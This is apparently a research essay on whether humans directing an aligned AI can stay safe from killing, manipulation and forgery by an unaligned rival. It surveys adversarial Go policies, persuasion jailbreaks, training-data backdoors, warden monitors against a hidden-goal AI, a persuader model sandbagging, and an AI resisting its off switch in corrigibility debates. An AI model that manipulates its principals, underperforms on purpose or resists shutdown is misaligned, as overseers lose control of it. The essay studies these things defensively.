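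Until then, dependence on workers is a good reason for an AI not to kill everybody. It also makes a threat to do so less believable, since carrying it out would also hurt the AI. But it does very little to protect the particular people who direct an aligned AI. A power plant needs electricians, but almost any trained electrician will do. The unaligned AI could kill Paul and everyone else on a short list of principals and still have enough electricians to run the plant.

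Robots would eventually free both sides from needing human workers. The aligned AI would still need its principals, because no robot can decide for Paul what he wants. The difference in fragility between the two sides should therefore grow as robots improve. If Cotra is right, people have perhaps a decade in which a plague would ruin the attacker too, or probably several decades if Lee is right.

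### Fooling a machine

Attackers can also target what an AI believes or how it behaves. The clearest example comes from Go, a game in which computers had been better than the best humans for years by 2022. That year, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that they had trained an opponent specifically to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In the published version, this opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level.

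The opponent lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged. People could learn the trick too, and one of the researchers, a strong amateur, used it to beat a top program without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers then trained it against the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defense and two others. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. This is discouraging for defenders, because Go has simple rules and the researchers knew roughly what kind of mistake to look for.

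An AI can be far better than any human at a task and still have a weakness that a human can exploit, as KataGo's record shows. Other powerful AIs may not have a comparable weakness. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself and faced few opponents that played strangely on purpose. A more general AI might notice that it was losing in an odd way and stop to think.

Language models share some weaknesses with people. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether well-known human persuasion techniques would get GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to do things it was supposed to refuse. Across 28,000 conversations, the techniques raised the share of requests it complied with from about 33% to 72%. The model wasn't one of the strongest even then, and newer models may resist better, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about future AI. But the results suggest that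 training on human writing can give a model human habits, including some that a manipulator can exploit.

An attacker could also corrupt an AI during training. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting about 250 documents in the training text was enough to give a language model a hidden flaw. The number stayed about the same for models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Most people would have expected an attacker to need a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to corrupt.

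The flaw was harmless, since it only made the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The models tested were much smaller than the leading ones, and nobody has shown that a few hundred documents could give an AI a new long-term goal. An attack on training data also comes too late once an AI has finished training, unless the AI keeps learning from what it reads.

These weaknesses reduce the advantage of having copies. Copies of the same AI can be fooled in the same ways, so one trick might work on all of them, whereas people usually differ in what fools them. An AI could lower this risk by running several different systems, but it would then have to make sure they all pursued the same goal.

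Ordinary hacking also threatens AI systems, although Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found no single answer to whether better AI will help attackers or defenders more.

### Shared weaknesses cancel

An aligned AI runs on the same kinds of chips as an unaligned one, needs the same grid and technicians, and can keep backups just as easily. If its designers trained it in a similar way, similar tricks will fool it. The strategy-stealing assumption compares an AI with a group of humans that has equal resources, so none of these strengths and weaknesses favors either side. The humans' AI and the other AI can attack each other's data centers. The remaining difference is that the humans' side also has to keep certain people alive and free from manipulation.

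The risk to machines, which both sides share, doesn't change the humans' chance of staying in the contest relative to the unaligned AI's. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of being knocked out by attacks on its machines, and the human side has an independent 5% chance of being knocked out by attacks on people. The AI then has an 80% chance of staying in the contest, and the humans have 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. If machines are much easier to destroy, so that the 20% becomes 60%, the chances fall to 40% and 38%. In both cases the humans' chance is 95% of the AI's, because 95% is their chance of withstanding the attacks on people.

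The strategy-stealing assumption can therefore fail even if Christiano's caveat is right. Infrastructure may well be the greater weakness, but both sides share it. This shared weakness does make human fragility matter less in absolute terms, since the gap between the two chances falls from four percentage points to two.

The calculation leaves out the attacker's choice of target. An attacker with limited resources will prefer whatever is easiest to attack, and if that is a data center, the weakness of human bodies may never matter. But the attacker might want the data center for itself, and killing the people who direct it would leave it intact. An unaligned AI could therefore prefer to attack people even where the machines would be easier to destroy.

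Another way of fooling an AI works only against the aligned side. An AI that serves Paul has to listen to Paul, so an attacker can forge a message from him, fake his voice on a call, or convince the AI that he has changed his mind when he hasn't. Paul can be healthy and have the same values while his AI carries out somebody else's orders. A paperclip maximizer takes orders from nobody, so it can't be fooled this way. Codes and secure channels should prevent most such forgeries, much as they do for banks and armies, but they can't help if someone has talked Paul into sending the message himself.

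## Can people be shielded from manipulation while their AI competes for them?

Paul can't simply stop listening to everyone who might manipulate him, because he needs to hear from other people to work out what he wants. In 2021 Christiano proposed a general plan he called decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation is the process by which people work out, alone and together, what they want. Competition includes making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting wars.

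Christiano worries that competition will distort deliberation by rewarding people for becoming good at winning fights, handing decisions to whichever AI is available first, and adopting whatever ideas spread most easily.

He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob. They could agree not to compete until they have decided what they want, but they would have to stop economic development as well as fighting, since whoever built more factories in the meantime would have an advantage later. Or they could compete now and think afterwards, but after many years of competition they would be different people. If they have aligned AI, they can compete and think at the same time. Their AIs earn money, fight and keep them safe while they think at their own pace, and once they know what they want, they tell the AIs how to use the gains. The plan works if the outcome of their thinking doesn't depend on how the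 contest is going.

Christiano pictured this taking ten years or more, perhaps a generation, though he conceded that might be unrealistically long. Waiting loses little if nobody takes advantage of it, since he guessed that each year of delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the total value. To keep slow thinkers from losing their share to faster ones, he expects people to reach agreements quickly, before the slow thinking is finished.

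One commenter doubted that people could stay out of the contest for so long. Competitors look for moves their opponents haven't imagined, and new technology keeps creating situations about which Paul has no settled wishes. His AI then has to ask him, which draws him back into the contest. A general instruction to make money and leave him in control wouldn't cover, for example, how much danger he would accept to resist a threat.

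### Talking to rivals

Christiano doesn't expect decoupling to work completely, because people can still persuade each other. Alice has good reasons to talk to Bob. He knows things she doesn't, and people usually argue best for views they hold themselves. People also need company to stay sane, and they can't settle a disagreement without talking. But every conversation gives Bob a chance to leave out inconvenient facts or play on Alice's fears. Knowing this, each of them has a reason to become smarter faster than the other, even if that means relying on an AI they don't trust.

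Alice and Bob could separate and think alone, possibly for a very long time. They could still trade, but they couldn't really learn from each other, so Alice would keep any mistake that only Bob would have noticed.

People could also agree not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt such rules, or it could split into communities with their own rules. Someone would have to define manipulation and catch people doing it, and Wei Dai said that approximately nobody was working on how to do this. The rules would also hurt people who have money for advertising or whose views sound best in a shouting match, so they might use their advantages while they still could. An agreement between people also doesn't restrain an unaligned AI unless they can detect and punish its manipulation.

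If Alice and Bob do separate, they have to meet again at some point, and by then either may have decided to deceive the other. Christiano suggests that they could share details of their history, or that each could join a new community created for the purpose, with members whose origins both sides trust. He calls these approaches exotic. A commenter suggested that without them, small groups whose members trust each other might go on thinking well but be unable to pass on what they learned, because outsiders would suspect a trick.

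The contest may also be over by the time the two sides meet. At the start, neither knew who would win, so both would have promised to treat the loser with respect. The winner has much less reason to promise this afterwards. The two sides could make a minimal promise early, or avoid finding out who is ahead until they have a fuller agreement.

### Filtering what Paul reads

A filter might let Paul keep talking to people. In a separate exchange, Wei Dai asked how anyone could avoid hostile messages without retreating into an "info bubble" of trusted people and AIs. Christiano answered that he would ignore most strangers, and that automated systems would read messages before he did and tell him what effect they were meant to have. People who wanted his attention would usually have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. Even a weak filter would then make attacks expensive. If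 it caught one hostile message in ten and the sender lost a $1,000 deposit each time, the average attempt would cost $100.

Christiano's main reason for optimism is that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as choosing one. Suppose an attacker's AI writes a thousand messages and sends the one it predicts is most likely to mislead Paul. Paul's AI, if it is equally capable, can read that message and predict that it is likely to mislead him.

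Paul's AI can also discount what he says after he reads a manipulative message. Suppose the AI is estimating whether he would approve of a project after ideal reflection, and starts at 50%. His ordinary judgment is right 80% of the time, so if he says yes, the AI raises its estimate to 80%. Now an attacker sends a message so persuasive that Paul would say yes whether or not he would approve after ideal reflection. If the AI accounts for this, its estimate stays at 50% when he says yes. The attacker has made Paul's answers less useful to the AI but hasn't gained control of it.

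This protection requires the AI to know what the attacker knows and to treat Paul's answer as evidence. Christiano pointed out that an aligned AI's deference to its principal is quite different from treating the principal's answer as evidence, and that nobody has defined ideal deliberation.

Wei Dai described an attack designed to get past such a filter. Somebody tells an AI to chat with Paul, for years if necessary, until he believes some moral theory and starts spreading it. Each message is something an ordinary person might say, but the AI drafts several versions and sends the one that best promotes the theory.

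Christiano thought the defender would notice after a while that the messages kept pushing in the same direction. But the defender can't see the rejected drafts, so it may not know whether somebody selected the messages or there are just good arguments for the theory. Christiano expected this to be a problem only if the right answer depends on things that other people know but Paul and his AI don't. Wei Dai was less hopeful about philosophy, where nobody has a reliable way to recognize mistakes and even a very capable AI might miss them.

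Wei Dai also worried about how a filter would affect honest people. Suppose Paul's AI learned what Wei Dai would normally say and treated anything unusual as a sign that an attacker had manipulated him. If Wei Dai then changed his mind about something important, his own AI might warn him that telling Paul would raise his risk of being blocked. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted people would say. People would need to discuss the filters with others to fix them, and the filters might treat that discussion as another attack.

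Christiano would rather judge a message by its likely effects than by whether it sounds like its sender, which avoids some of this. He would also put off hard moral questions until the dangerous period is over. He worried more that people wouldn't wait, and would keep arguing on the internet while telling their AIs not to protect them. He compared the whole problem to computer security, which isn't especially hard in principle but may still be too hard for civilization to handle.

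### A second AI that gives advice

A weaker kind of filter leaves every message unchanged but warns the user when something looks wrong. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) tested this with 120 people, who each made four decisions while talking to an AI: choosing between job candidates, deciding which files a coding assistant could open, picking a business strategy and investing in a fund. In two of these conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Half of the conditions included a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could privately warn the user.

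The warden reduced the hostile AI's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. It helped least with hiring, where the drop of 19 percentage points could have been due to chance.

The warden was an older and weaker model than the AI it monitored, which is encouraging for people whose attacker has a better AI than they do. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which AI played the user. The hostile AI succeeded in 34.7% of them without a warden, 13.5% with a weaker warden and 10.8% with a warden as capable as the hostile AI. But the simulated users were poor substitutes for people, because each model made nearly the same decision every time.

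The warden's main drawback is false alarms. It made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to take good advice from an honest AI. In the hiring task, it often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the user.

Whether the warden is worth having depends on how many conversations are hostile and how much harm manipulation does. It prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 hostile conversations and causes about 9 in every 100 honest ones. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, it does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of conversations are hostile, and most of Paul's are presumably honest. But if one successful manipulation is 100 times as harmful as one missed piece of good advice, the warden is worth having even when only one conversation in 400 is hostile. Someone who directs a powerful AI should therefore accept many more false alarms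 than someone choosing a hotel.

The experiment also made the warden's job fairly easy. Each task had a better and a worse answer, and the whole attack took place in one conversation of about ten turns. A warden that sees only Paul's chats wouldn't notice if his staff had all read the same misleading report.

### Warnings and practice

The easiest way to shield people is to tell them that an AI may be trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. They tested a short warning that language models can present one side of an issue and that people can instruct the models to persuade or manipulate. Participants then discussed politics with an AI that was trying to change their opinion.

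The warning cut the change by about 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). People who also learned which side the AI would argue for weren't significantly better protected. The warning didn't measurably reduce trust in AI generally, which suggests people weren't just becoming suspicious of everything it said.

The results come from a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions right after the chat, and nobody knows whether people would still resist after seeing the warning a hundred times. Even if they did, the warning would only halve the effect of each conversation. In the earlier example of an attacker who speaks to someone every week, the total effect would level off at more than 25 points instead of more than 50.

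Labeling a message as AI-written seems to protect people less. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) report that such labels didn't reliably reduce a message's influence in earlier studies. They tried a more active kind of training, a game in which people play the part of a language model. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and learn which replies earn a reward. This shows them how a model can flatter people or play on their emotions.

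The study had 274 participants, some of whom watched a video about the history of AI instead of playing the game. Each then met an AI that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no good reason, or recommended a hotel. The game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which would lower a 50% chance of giving in to about 37%. The result was barely statistically significant, and the true effect could be very small.

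Fewer people gave to the charity as well, so the training may have made people harder to persuade even for a good cause. Among those who did pay, the trained group gave more to the charity on average and less to the swindler. This may reflect better judgment, but the game may have changed which people paid, so the comparison isn't a fair test of that.

General lessons won't prepare people for a trick that nobody has seen. Tom Davidson's *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposes using AI to find such tricks first:

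1. In a secure setting, developers train a "persuader" AI to convince people of both true and false statements, using any method that works.
2. An "analyser" AI studies the conversations and describes the manipulation techniques in terms people can understand.
3. Developers train limited "detector" AIs to recognize those techniques and warn people about them.
4. The persuader tries again against people who have a detector, and the cycle repeats until it stops finding new tricks.

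Developers would do this for every new generation of AI. The version they released would never have practiced manipulating people, and the detectors would already be able to recognize the tricks it might invent. Developers could also train AIs to argue in ways that work better for true claims than for false ones.

Davidson thinks this could help a lot or hardly at all. He doubts it would work against superintelligent AI, whose techniques people might not understand. A misaligned persuader could perform badly on purpose to keep its best techniques secret, or someone could leak them before the defenses were ready. The detectors could also miss manipulation by omission, such as an AI that never says anything good about a group it wants to undermine. Davidson suggests looking for such patterns across many conversations.

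His head start applies to AIs that a developer has trained and can prevent from practicing manipulation. A rival's unaligned AI could practice on its own. The human side could still win the race if it had 99% of the resources and ran far more experiments, but experiments on people take time. The short conversations used to train a detector might include no examples of the slow change in values that would matter most.

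### Advisers who want different things

Paul could also listen to several AIs with different aims and let them compete. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that this can work even if he can't fully trust any of them.

Their example is a doctor who takes advice from AIs that drug companies sponsor. Suppose drug A would do a patient 0.6 units of good and drug B would do 0.4. Company A's adviser adds 0.2 to the value of its own drug and subtracts 0.2 from its rival's, so it values the drugs at 0.8 and 0.2. Company B's adviser has the opposite bias and values them at 0.4 and 0.6, so on its own it would recommend the worse drug. But the average of the two valuations is 0.6 and 0.4, the true values the doctor wants.

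The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals comes close to the user's goal. In symbols, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world. Here U₁ to Uₖ are the advisers' goals as numbers, u is the user's goal, and ε is the largest remaining error. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

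The theorem concerns an *equilibrium*, a situation in which no adviser can gain by changing its behavior alone. It says that the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser, and the proof takes four steps:

1. Any adviser could switch to giving the advice that a perfectly aligned adviser would give.
2. In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so each does at least as well as it would if it switched.
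3. The same is then true of the weighted average of their goals.
4. That average matches the user's goal to within ε, once in equilibrium and once after the switch, so the user loses at most 2ε.

The third step requires the switch to have the same result whichever adviser makes it. This holds if one honest adviser could tell the user enough to find the best action, or if the user tests all the advisers and then deals only with the best one.

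Competition can't correct a bias that all the advisers share. Suppose both drug companies also gain 0.2 when the doctor prescribes any drug rather than none. No weighted average removes this bias, so ε is 0.1 and the doctor could lose as much as 0.2. AI advisers might share a much more serious bias, such as wanting people to hand over more power to AI. The theorem covers only what one adviser could gain by changing its behavior alone, so it doesn't apply to advisers who make a secret deal.

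Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylized, since it assumes that the user knows how each adviser behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it says, and that the advisers fix their behavior in advance. They also tested how likely a suitable average is to exist. Using 100 versions of one language model, each with a different prompt, they found mixtures that matched a target set of moral judgments with about half the error of the best single version. A simple average didn't work nearly as well, and for movie ratings it was worse than the best single version. In simulated games, adding a second adviser usually helped the user a lot.

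In this model, the advisers can change the user's beliefs but not their goal. Rival advisers could therefore help the politician, whose AI misled her about a colleague. However, the theorem's guarantee does not apply to Paul if the advisers can change what he wants. They might even have to compete by changing his goal, since an adviser whose goal he came to share would no longer need to mislead him.

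### Losing good values without an enemy

Protection from enemies doesn't help if Paul's own AI changes his values by accident, a problem Wei Dai raised in 2018. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and Dai saw no reason to think human values are any different. An aligned AI could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such strange situations, that their moral development couldn't keep up.

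A filter wouldn't catch this, because the AI isn't trying to manipulate anyone and Paul may be delighted with everything it does. The AI could slow down, but it would have to know which changes were harmful. A reply to Wei Dai's post *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* notes that the same change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. It adds that it will get harder for AIs to work out what people would have valued if AI had never existed.

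Wei Dai also questioned whether people think well without competition. Modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and, in his view, spread largely because societies that adopted them conquered others or made their neighbors fear conquest. People argue carefully partly to impress others and advance their careers. If AI handles all the competition, these pressures may disappear, and beliefs could drift the way fashions in clothing do.

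Christiano shares some of this worry. He gives the example of a community whose reasoning is so bad that it reaches insane conclusions about how to use its resources. It would normally lose to people with more accurate views, but under perfect decoupling it keeps its full share. He thinks careful people could replace some of the discipline of competition by asking which of their choices would make them lose in open competition and whether they still endorse those choices. Societies could also keep safer forms of competition, such as competing to be the best place to live.

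The two disagreed most about whether people recover from bad ideas. Wei Dai thought standards of reasoning were already getting worse. People close to him had become certain that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen, and he couldn't talk them out of it. He had considered one of them sane enough to trust with much of his money. Christiano saw little evidence that such decline becomes permanent. He added that many scenarios where societies slide backwards depend on threats of violence or insecure property, which decoupling is supposed to remove.

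Wei Dai thought humanity would easily lose more than 50% of the future's potential value to bad deliberation. Christiano guessed a loss of 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. Neither estimate was based on a calculation, and both cover all bad deliberation, whether or not an attacker causes it.

Christiano thought competition might prevent half of the easy failures and few of the hard ones. On his numbers, losing that protection would reduce the future's value by about 5%. That loss could be worth accepting if competition would otherwise do more damage by distorting people's values. If Wei Dai is right that good reasoning depends on competition, the loss could be several times larger.

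Christiano's low estimate also assumes that most people will eventually abandon a bad idea, which they can do only if they haven't already told their AI to make it permanent. He considers this kind of lock-in the main cause of the easy failures and one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He would be inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI makes possible, though he admits this is paternalistic.

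## Could an aligned AI's goal be defined so that attacking people gains nothing?

An attacker can redirect Paul's AI through Paul only because its goal refers to him as he is today. Its designers could instead base the goal on something harder to tamper with, such as a record of what he wanted last year or a prediction of what he would want after thinking for a very long time.

Suppose Paul's AI runs a group of factories and an attacker wants them. The attacker can kill Paul, persuade him to give the factories away, or forge a message from him. How well each attack works depends on how the AI's designers defined "what Paul wants".

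| The AI serves | If the attacker kills Paul | If the attacker persuades Paul | If the attacker forges a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Paul says now | The AI has nobody to ask and only old instructions to follow | The AI hands over the factories | The AI hands them over unless it spots the forgery |
| What Paul wanted on a recorded date | The goal survives as long as the record does | Nothing changes, unless the attacker got to him before that date | The attacker has to alter the record itself |
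| What Paul would conclude after protected reflection | The goal survives, but the AI can't learn anything more from him | The AI can discount what he says | The message is only one piece of evidence about him |
| What a preserved Paul will say when revived | The attacker has to find and destroy the preserved body | The attacker has to wait until he wakes up | The attacker has to fake his revival |

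The recorded date does best against all three attacks, but it prevents Paul from changing the goal when he learns something new. If he wrote in January that the profits should go to a certain charity, and learned in June that the charity was a fraud, his AI would keep paying it. He would also lose the main benefit of flexible influence. Christiano has a related reason not to freeze today's values. He thinks he is "more right" than earlier generations were, so he is open to the possibility that later ones will be more right still.

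Paul could record how he would like to make up his mind, rather than what he currently thinks. That leads to the third definition, which alignment researchers have given by far the most attention.

### A goal that refers to a hypothetical person

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. The reference entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

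In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to turn the idea into an exact goal. The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* outlines his construction, which starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and a description of an environment where the modeled person can think, for centuries if necessary. This thinking produces a *utility function*, a rule that scores every outcome, and the AI tries to get the highest score it can.

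The AI only has to reason about what this enormous simulation would probably produce, without running it, much as a mathematician can know that a sum is even without adding it up.

If the goal is defined by a model of Paul, killing the real Paul no longer affects it. The AI may not yet have worked out what the goal is, but it can make as many copies of the definition as it likes. Persuading the real Paul also achieves nothing, because the modeled Paul never hears the argument.

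Christiano said this was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

This definition has serious problems. Nobody can yet make a good enough model of a brain. An AI might be clever enough to seize power but still be bad at reasoning about something so abstract. And a person who has spent centuries thinking in an artificial environment would be very unlike anybody who has ever lived, so he might go mad, or calmly reach conclusions that would horrify the real Paul.

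*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also objects that this sort of approach only postpones the problem. It does, but the objection is weaker here than it sounds, because the strategy-stealing assumption is meant to let people put off deciding what they want. The difficulty is making sure they can still decide later.

### A chain of protected people

A later proposal, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, stays closer to real people. This 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is mainly about getting an AI to tell us truthfully what it knows. For example, a camera may show a diamond safe in a vault because a thief has put a picture in front of the lens. The AI may know this, and we want it to tell us.

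An appendix to the report describes how truthful answers like these could define an AI's goal:

1. The AI predicts various versions of Paul as he might be tomorrow. One has had dinner, say, and another has missed it. Today's Paul asks what happened to each of them and picks the one he would rather delegate to.
2. That Paul picks a favorite from the possible Pauls of the following day, and so on for a very long time.
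3. The AI chooses what to do today by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

Each Paul only has to judge what happens to him over about a day, which is much easier than judging the distant future. He can also delegate to someone else if he is about to die or thinks that person would decide more wisely.

This seems to protect fairly well against crude manipulation and forgery, because the AI has to explain *why* tomorrow's Paul looks and sounds normal. The answer might be that he is an actor or that tiny computers are controlling his neurons, and today's Paul wouldn't delegate to either of those. But the report also raises the worry that people's development could go wrong in a vast number of ways without their noticing any obvious problem, which it treats as a separate issue.

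Small risks could also add up. Nobody knows the real daily risk, but if each daily handover had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chain would have about a 69% chance of lasting ten years and less than a 3% chance of lasting a hundred. The report treats this risk as essentially inevitable, because people already rely on a similar chain whenever they make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow. That comparison is fair, but in ordinary life people don't usually face a superhuman attacker looking for the handover most likely to fail.

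The chain protects people much less against being killed. Its links are people who could actually be alive in the futures the AI is considering, so a plague that kills everybody leaves nobody to delegate to. The report assumes that it is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while an AI gathers flexible influence for them. That amounts to assuming that bodily fragility isn't a big problem, so we can't use the report to solve it.

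There seems to be a trade-off between the two proposals. An attacker can't kill the hypothetical person in the 2012 proposal, but that person may be too strange to trust. The people in the 2021 chain are much more familiar, but an attacker can kill them.

The definition remains unfinished. The appendix is meant as an illustration, not a precise proposal. A later account of ARC's research plan still lists a function for scoring an AI's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, among the things the plan needs. The function could be slow and impractical, but it would have to be mathematically well defined.

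### Predicting Paul wrongly

A goal defined by what a predicted person would want depends on the prediction being accurate. In the 2019 discussion, Wei Dai pointed out that an AI could correctly learn what Paul Christiano wants today but learn the wrong way to reflect on it. It could also start from a mistaken model of his mind, or model the wrong person. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and that the main way things are likely to fail is that it isn't.

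Killing Paul makes such errors harder to correct. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that his AI correctly predicts what he would decide after reflection 90% of the time while it can ask him questions, but only 70% of the time after he is dead. His death is then a serious loss even if we only count whether he gets what he wanted. But his AI still has a goal, so it will keep running and defending the factories. The attacker therefore gains no factories, which is a much better result than if the AI stopped working when its principal died.

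An attacker may therefore attack the prediction. It could plant false diaries or send the AI misleading information about how people like Paul tend to change. These attacks are harder to carry out than forging one message, because the AI can compare many sources, but they are harder for Paul to notice, because nothing happens to him.

Some mistakes would be hard to fix even if every prediction were accurate. Suppose a Paul far along the chain realizes that his AI should have bought more land years ago. The AI should treat this as a reason to buy land now, but doing so would lead to a different future in which this particular Paul never exists. If he knows how the process works, he may prefer to report that everything is fine. *Eliciting latent knowledge* acknowledges that the AI should learn from people who wish it had acted differently, and that this makes the proposal significantly more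 complicated.

### When Paul disagrees with his wiser self

Suppose Paul tells his AI to give the factories away. If the AI obeys, attackers can still succeed by persuading Paul or forging his instructions. To prevent this, the AI must be willing to refuse when it predicts that Paul would object after proper reflection. But then it might also refuse an instruction that Paul himself gives because he has noticed a real mistake.

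Alignment researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it. In a well-known definition from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a corrigible AI must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or switch it off, and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. Christiano uses the word more broadly, for an AI that keeps its user informed and in control. He also thinks of control in terms of *preferences on reflection*, meaning what the user really prefers rather than what they happen to say when asked.

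Wei Dai saw a conflict between the two. MIRI's idea was meant to guarantee that someone could always press the off switch. If an AI concludes, rightly or wrongly, that Paul would on reflection want it to keep running, it will try to stop him from physically pressing the switch.

Christiano answered that satisfying someone's preferences on reflection isn't the same as being corrigible, but he expects people to want, among other things, an AI they can correct. He said they might not want this on reflection, and that it may be worth enforcing corrigibility anyway for robustness.

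Christiano had suggested that we shouldn't expect a user to be unhappy now with the AI's corrigibility if they would be happy with it on reflection. This still confused another commenter, Issa Rice, who objected that people on reflection would disagree with their present selves about many things, since "that is the whole point of reflection". Christiano replied that he meant a person's actual preferences, which any particular process of reflection might fail to capture. For example, he might become selfish while reflecting and want things that he now opposes.

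Christiano also expects that if a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people decides not to be corrigible, it will be right on average. This may be true, but it doesn't help Paul much, because an AI that has misunderstood him will be just as sure that it knows better, and he can't find out which kind he has by asking it. Being right on average also gives little protection against an attacker who can look for the cases where the AI is wrong.

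The AI could always stop when Paul tells it to, but wait, say, a month before obeying an instruction to give anything away. An attacker who persuaded Paul would then get an idle AI instead of the factories. The attacker would still gain something, because nobody is defending the factories while the AI is off, but much less than if the AI handed them over.

### Building a judge that is harder to fool

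In the same discussion, Christiano said he had no strong view about whether an AI should be corrigible to the user or to another principal, such as "a hypothetical version of the user who is more secure". Wei Dai replied that he had little idea what this meant. Christiano's work on *security amplification* suggests one way to make sense of it.

Security amplification is part of *iterated amplification*, a method Christiano proposed for training a capable AI from human judgments. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones and giving these to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new AI to produce the whole group's answers by itself, and this AI becomes the assistant for the next round. Each round should produce a more capable AI than the last.

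*Universality and security amplification* discusses whether each round can also make the system harder to attack, where an attack is a series of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. The hope is to combine many corrigible agents into a group that is harder to attack than any member, then repeat the process until the system is secure.

The group is secure because no member ever sees a whole message. Suppose somebody sends Paul a brilliant speech urging him to give up his factories. One helper might check a single factual claim, while another compares the requested transfer with Paul's standing instructions. Nobody reads the whole speech, so its emotional appeal can't sway anyone.

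Small pieces are also easier to test. If the questions given to a helper are so short that only a million are possible, developers could in principle check its answer to every one. A 300-word message with ten choices for each word can take 10³⁰⁰ forms, and nobody could check more than a tiny fraction. An attacker who can search those forms well may find one that works.

The restriction makes the helpers less capable. A good translator relies on a feel for the language that she couldn't write down as rules. A team whose members each see only two words can't use that feel, so it has to rely on explicit rules and will probably translate worse. Similarly, Paul might recognize a plan as cruel only when he sees all of it, so breaking it into harmless-looking pieces would lose part of the moral judgment the AI is supposed to learn from him.

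The group also has to judge plans that no person can understand. Wei Dai noted that an AI that takes only actions a human can understand can't match a superhuman strategy. He took Christiano to want a weaker requirement, that people with AI assistants can evaluate the case for an action without fully understanding it. This would let the AI compete, but only if the group's evaluations are reliable.

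A group can make mistakes when it splits up a question, much as a programmer can write a faulty program out of instructions that all work. The training step can also introduce new weaknesses, like those of the Go programs that lost to amateur tricks, and splitting up questions doesn't remove them.

Some research on related methods is discouraging. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones, and includes iterated amplification among the methods for doing this. It measures strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the AI was 400 points stronger than its overseer, and less often when the gap was larger. The examples don't test whether splitting up messages stops manipulation, but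 they suggest that nobody should rely on a group of weak judges to control a much stronger AI.

### Paul also wants to live

Even if all of this works and Paul's AI has a perfect, well-protected account of what he would conclude, the attacker can still threaten to kill him. The AI will correctly predict that Paul would rather give up a few factories than die, so it may hand them over. If Paul mattered only as a source of instructions, the AI could ignore the threat.

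Changing the definition therefore doesn't remove the incentive to take hostages. Paul could tell his AI in advance never to give in to threats, which might discourage them if the attacker believed it. But he would be risking his life on the attacker believing it, and many people would refuse.

### Storing Paul

The fourth definition relies on preserving Paul himself, rather than a record or prediction of him. His AI would gather flexible influence while he was in storage, then revive him once it was safe and ask him what to do. Christiano thinks this is workable but almost certainly unnecessary.

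Preserving people to revive them later isn't workable with today's technology. Clinics routinely freeze human embryos and revive them years later, but nobody has revived a person, or even a mouse, after long-term storage at very low temperatures. Preserving a brain's structure is easier than reviving it. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for preserving a whole pig brain so well that its fine connections were visible under an electron microscope, but the method uses a chemical that kills the tissue as it fixes it in place.

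Reviving a brain preserved this way would probably mean scanning it and running a detailed copy on a computer. Researchers have made quick progress toward such copies, but may still need decades to make one, if it is possible at all. A map of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has roughly 86 billion. Even a complete map would leave out some of what we need to know about how the neurons behave. Christiano's confidence makes more sense if aligned AI develops the technology before anyone has to use it.

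A frozen body is also a poor backup, because it stays in one place and needs constant cooling. A scan would be much safer, because people could copy it and keep the copies on different continents, as an AI can with its weights. If such a scan could think and decide as Paul would, he would no longer be much easier to destroy than the unaligned AI.

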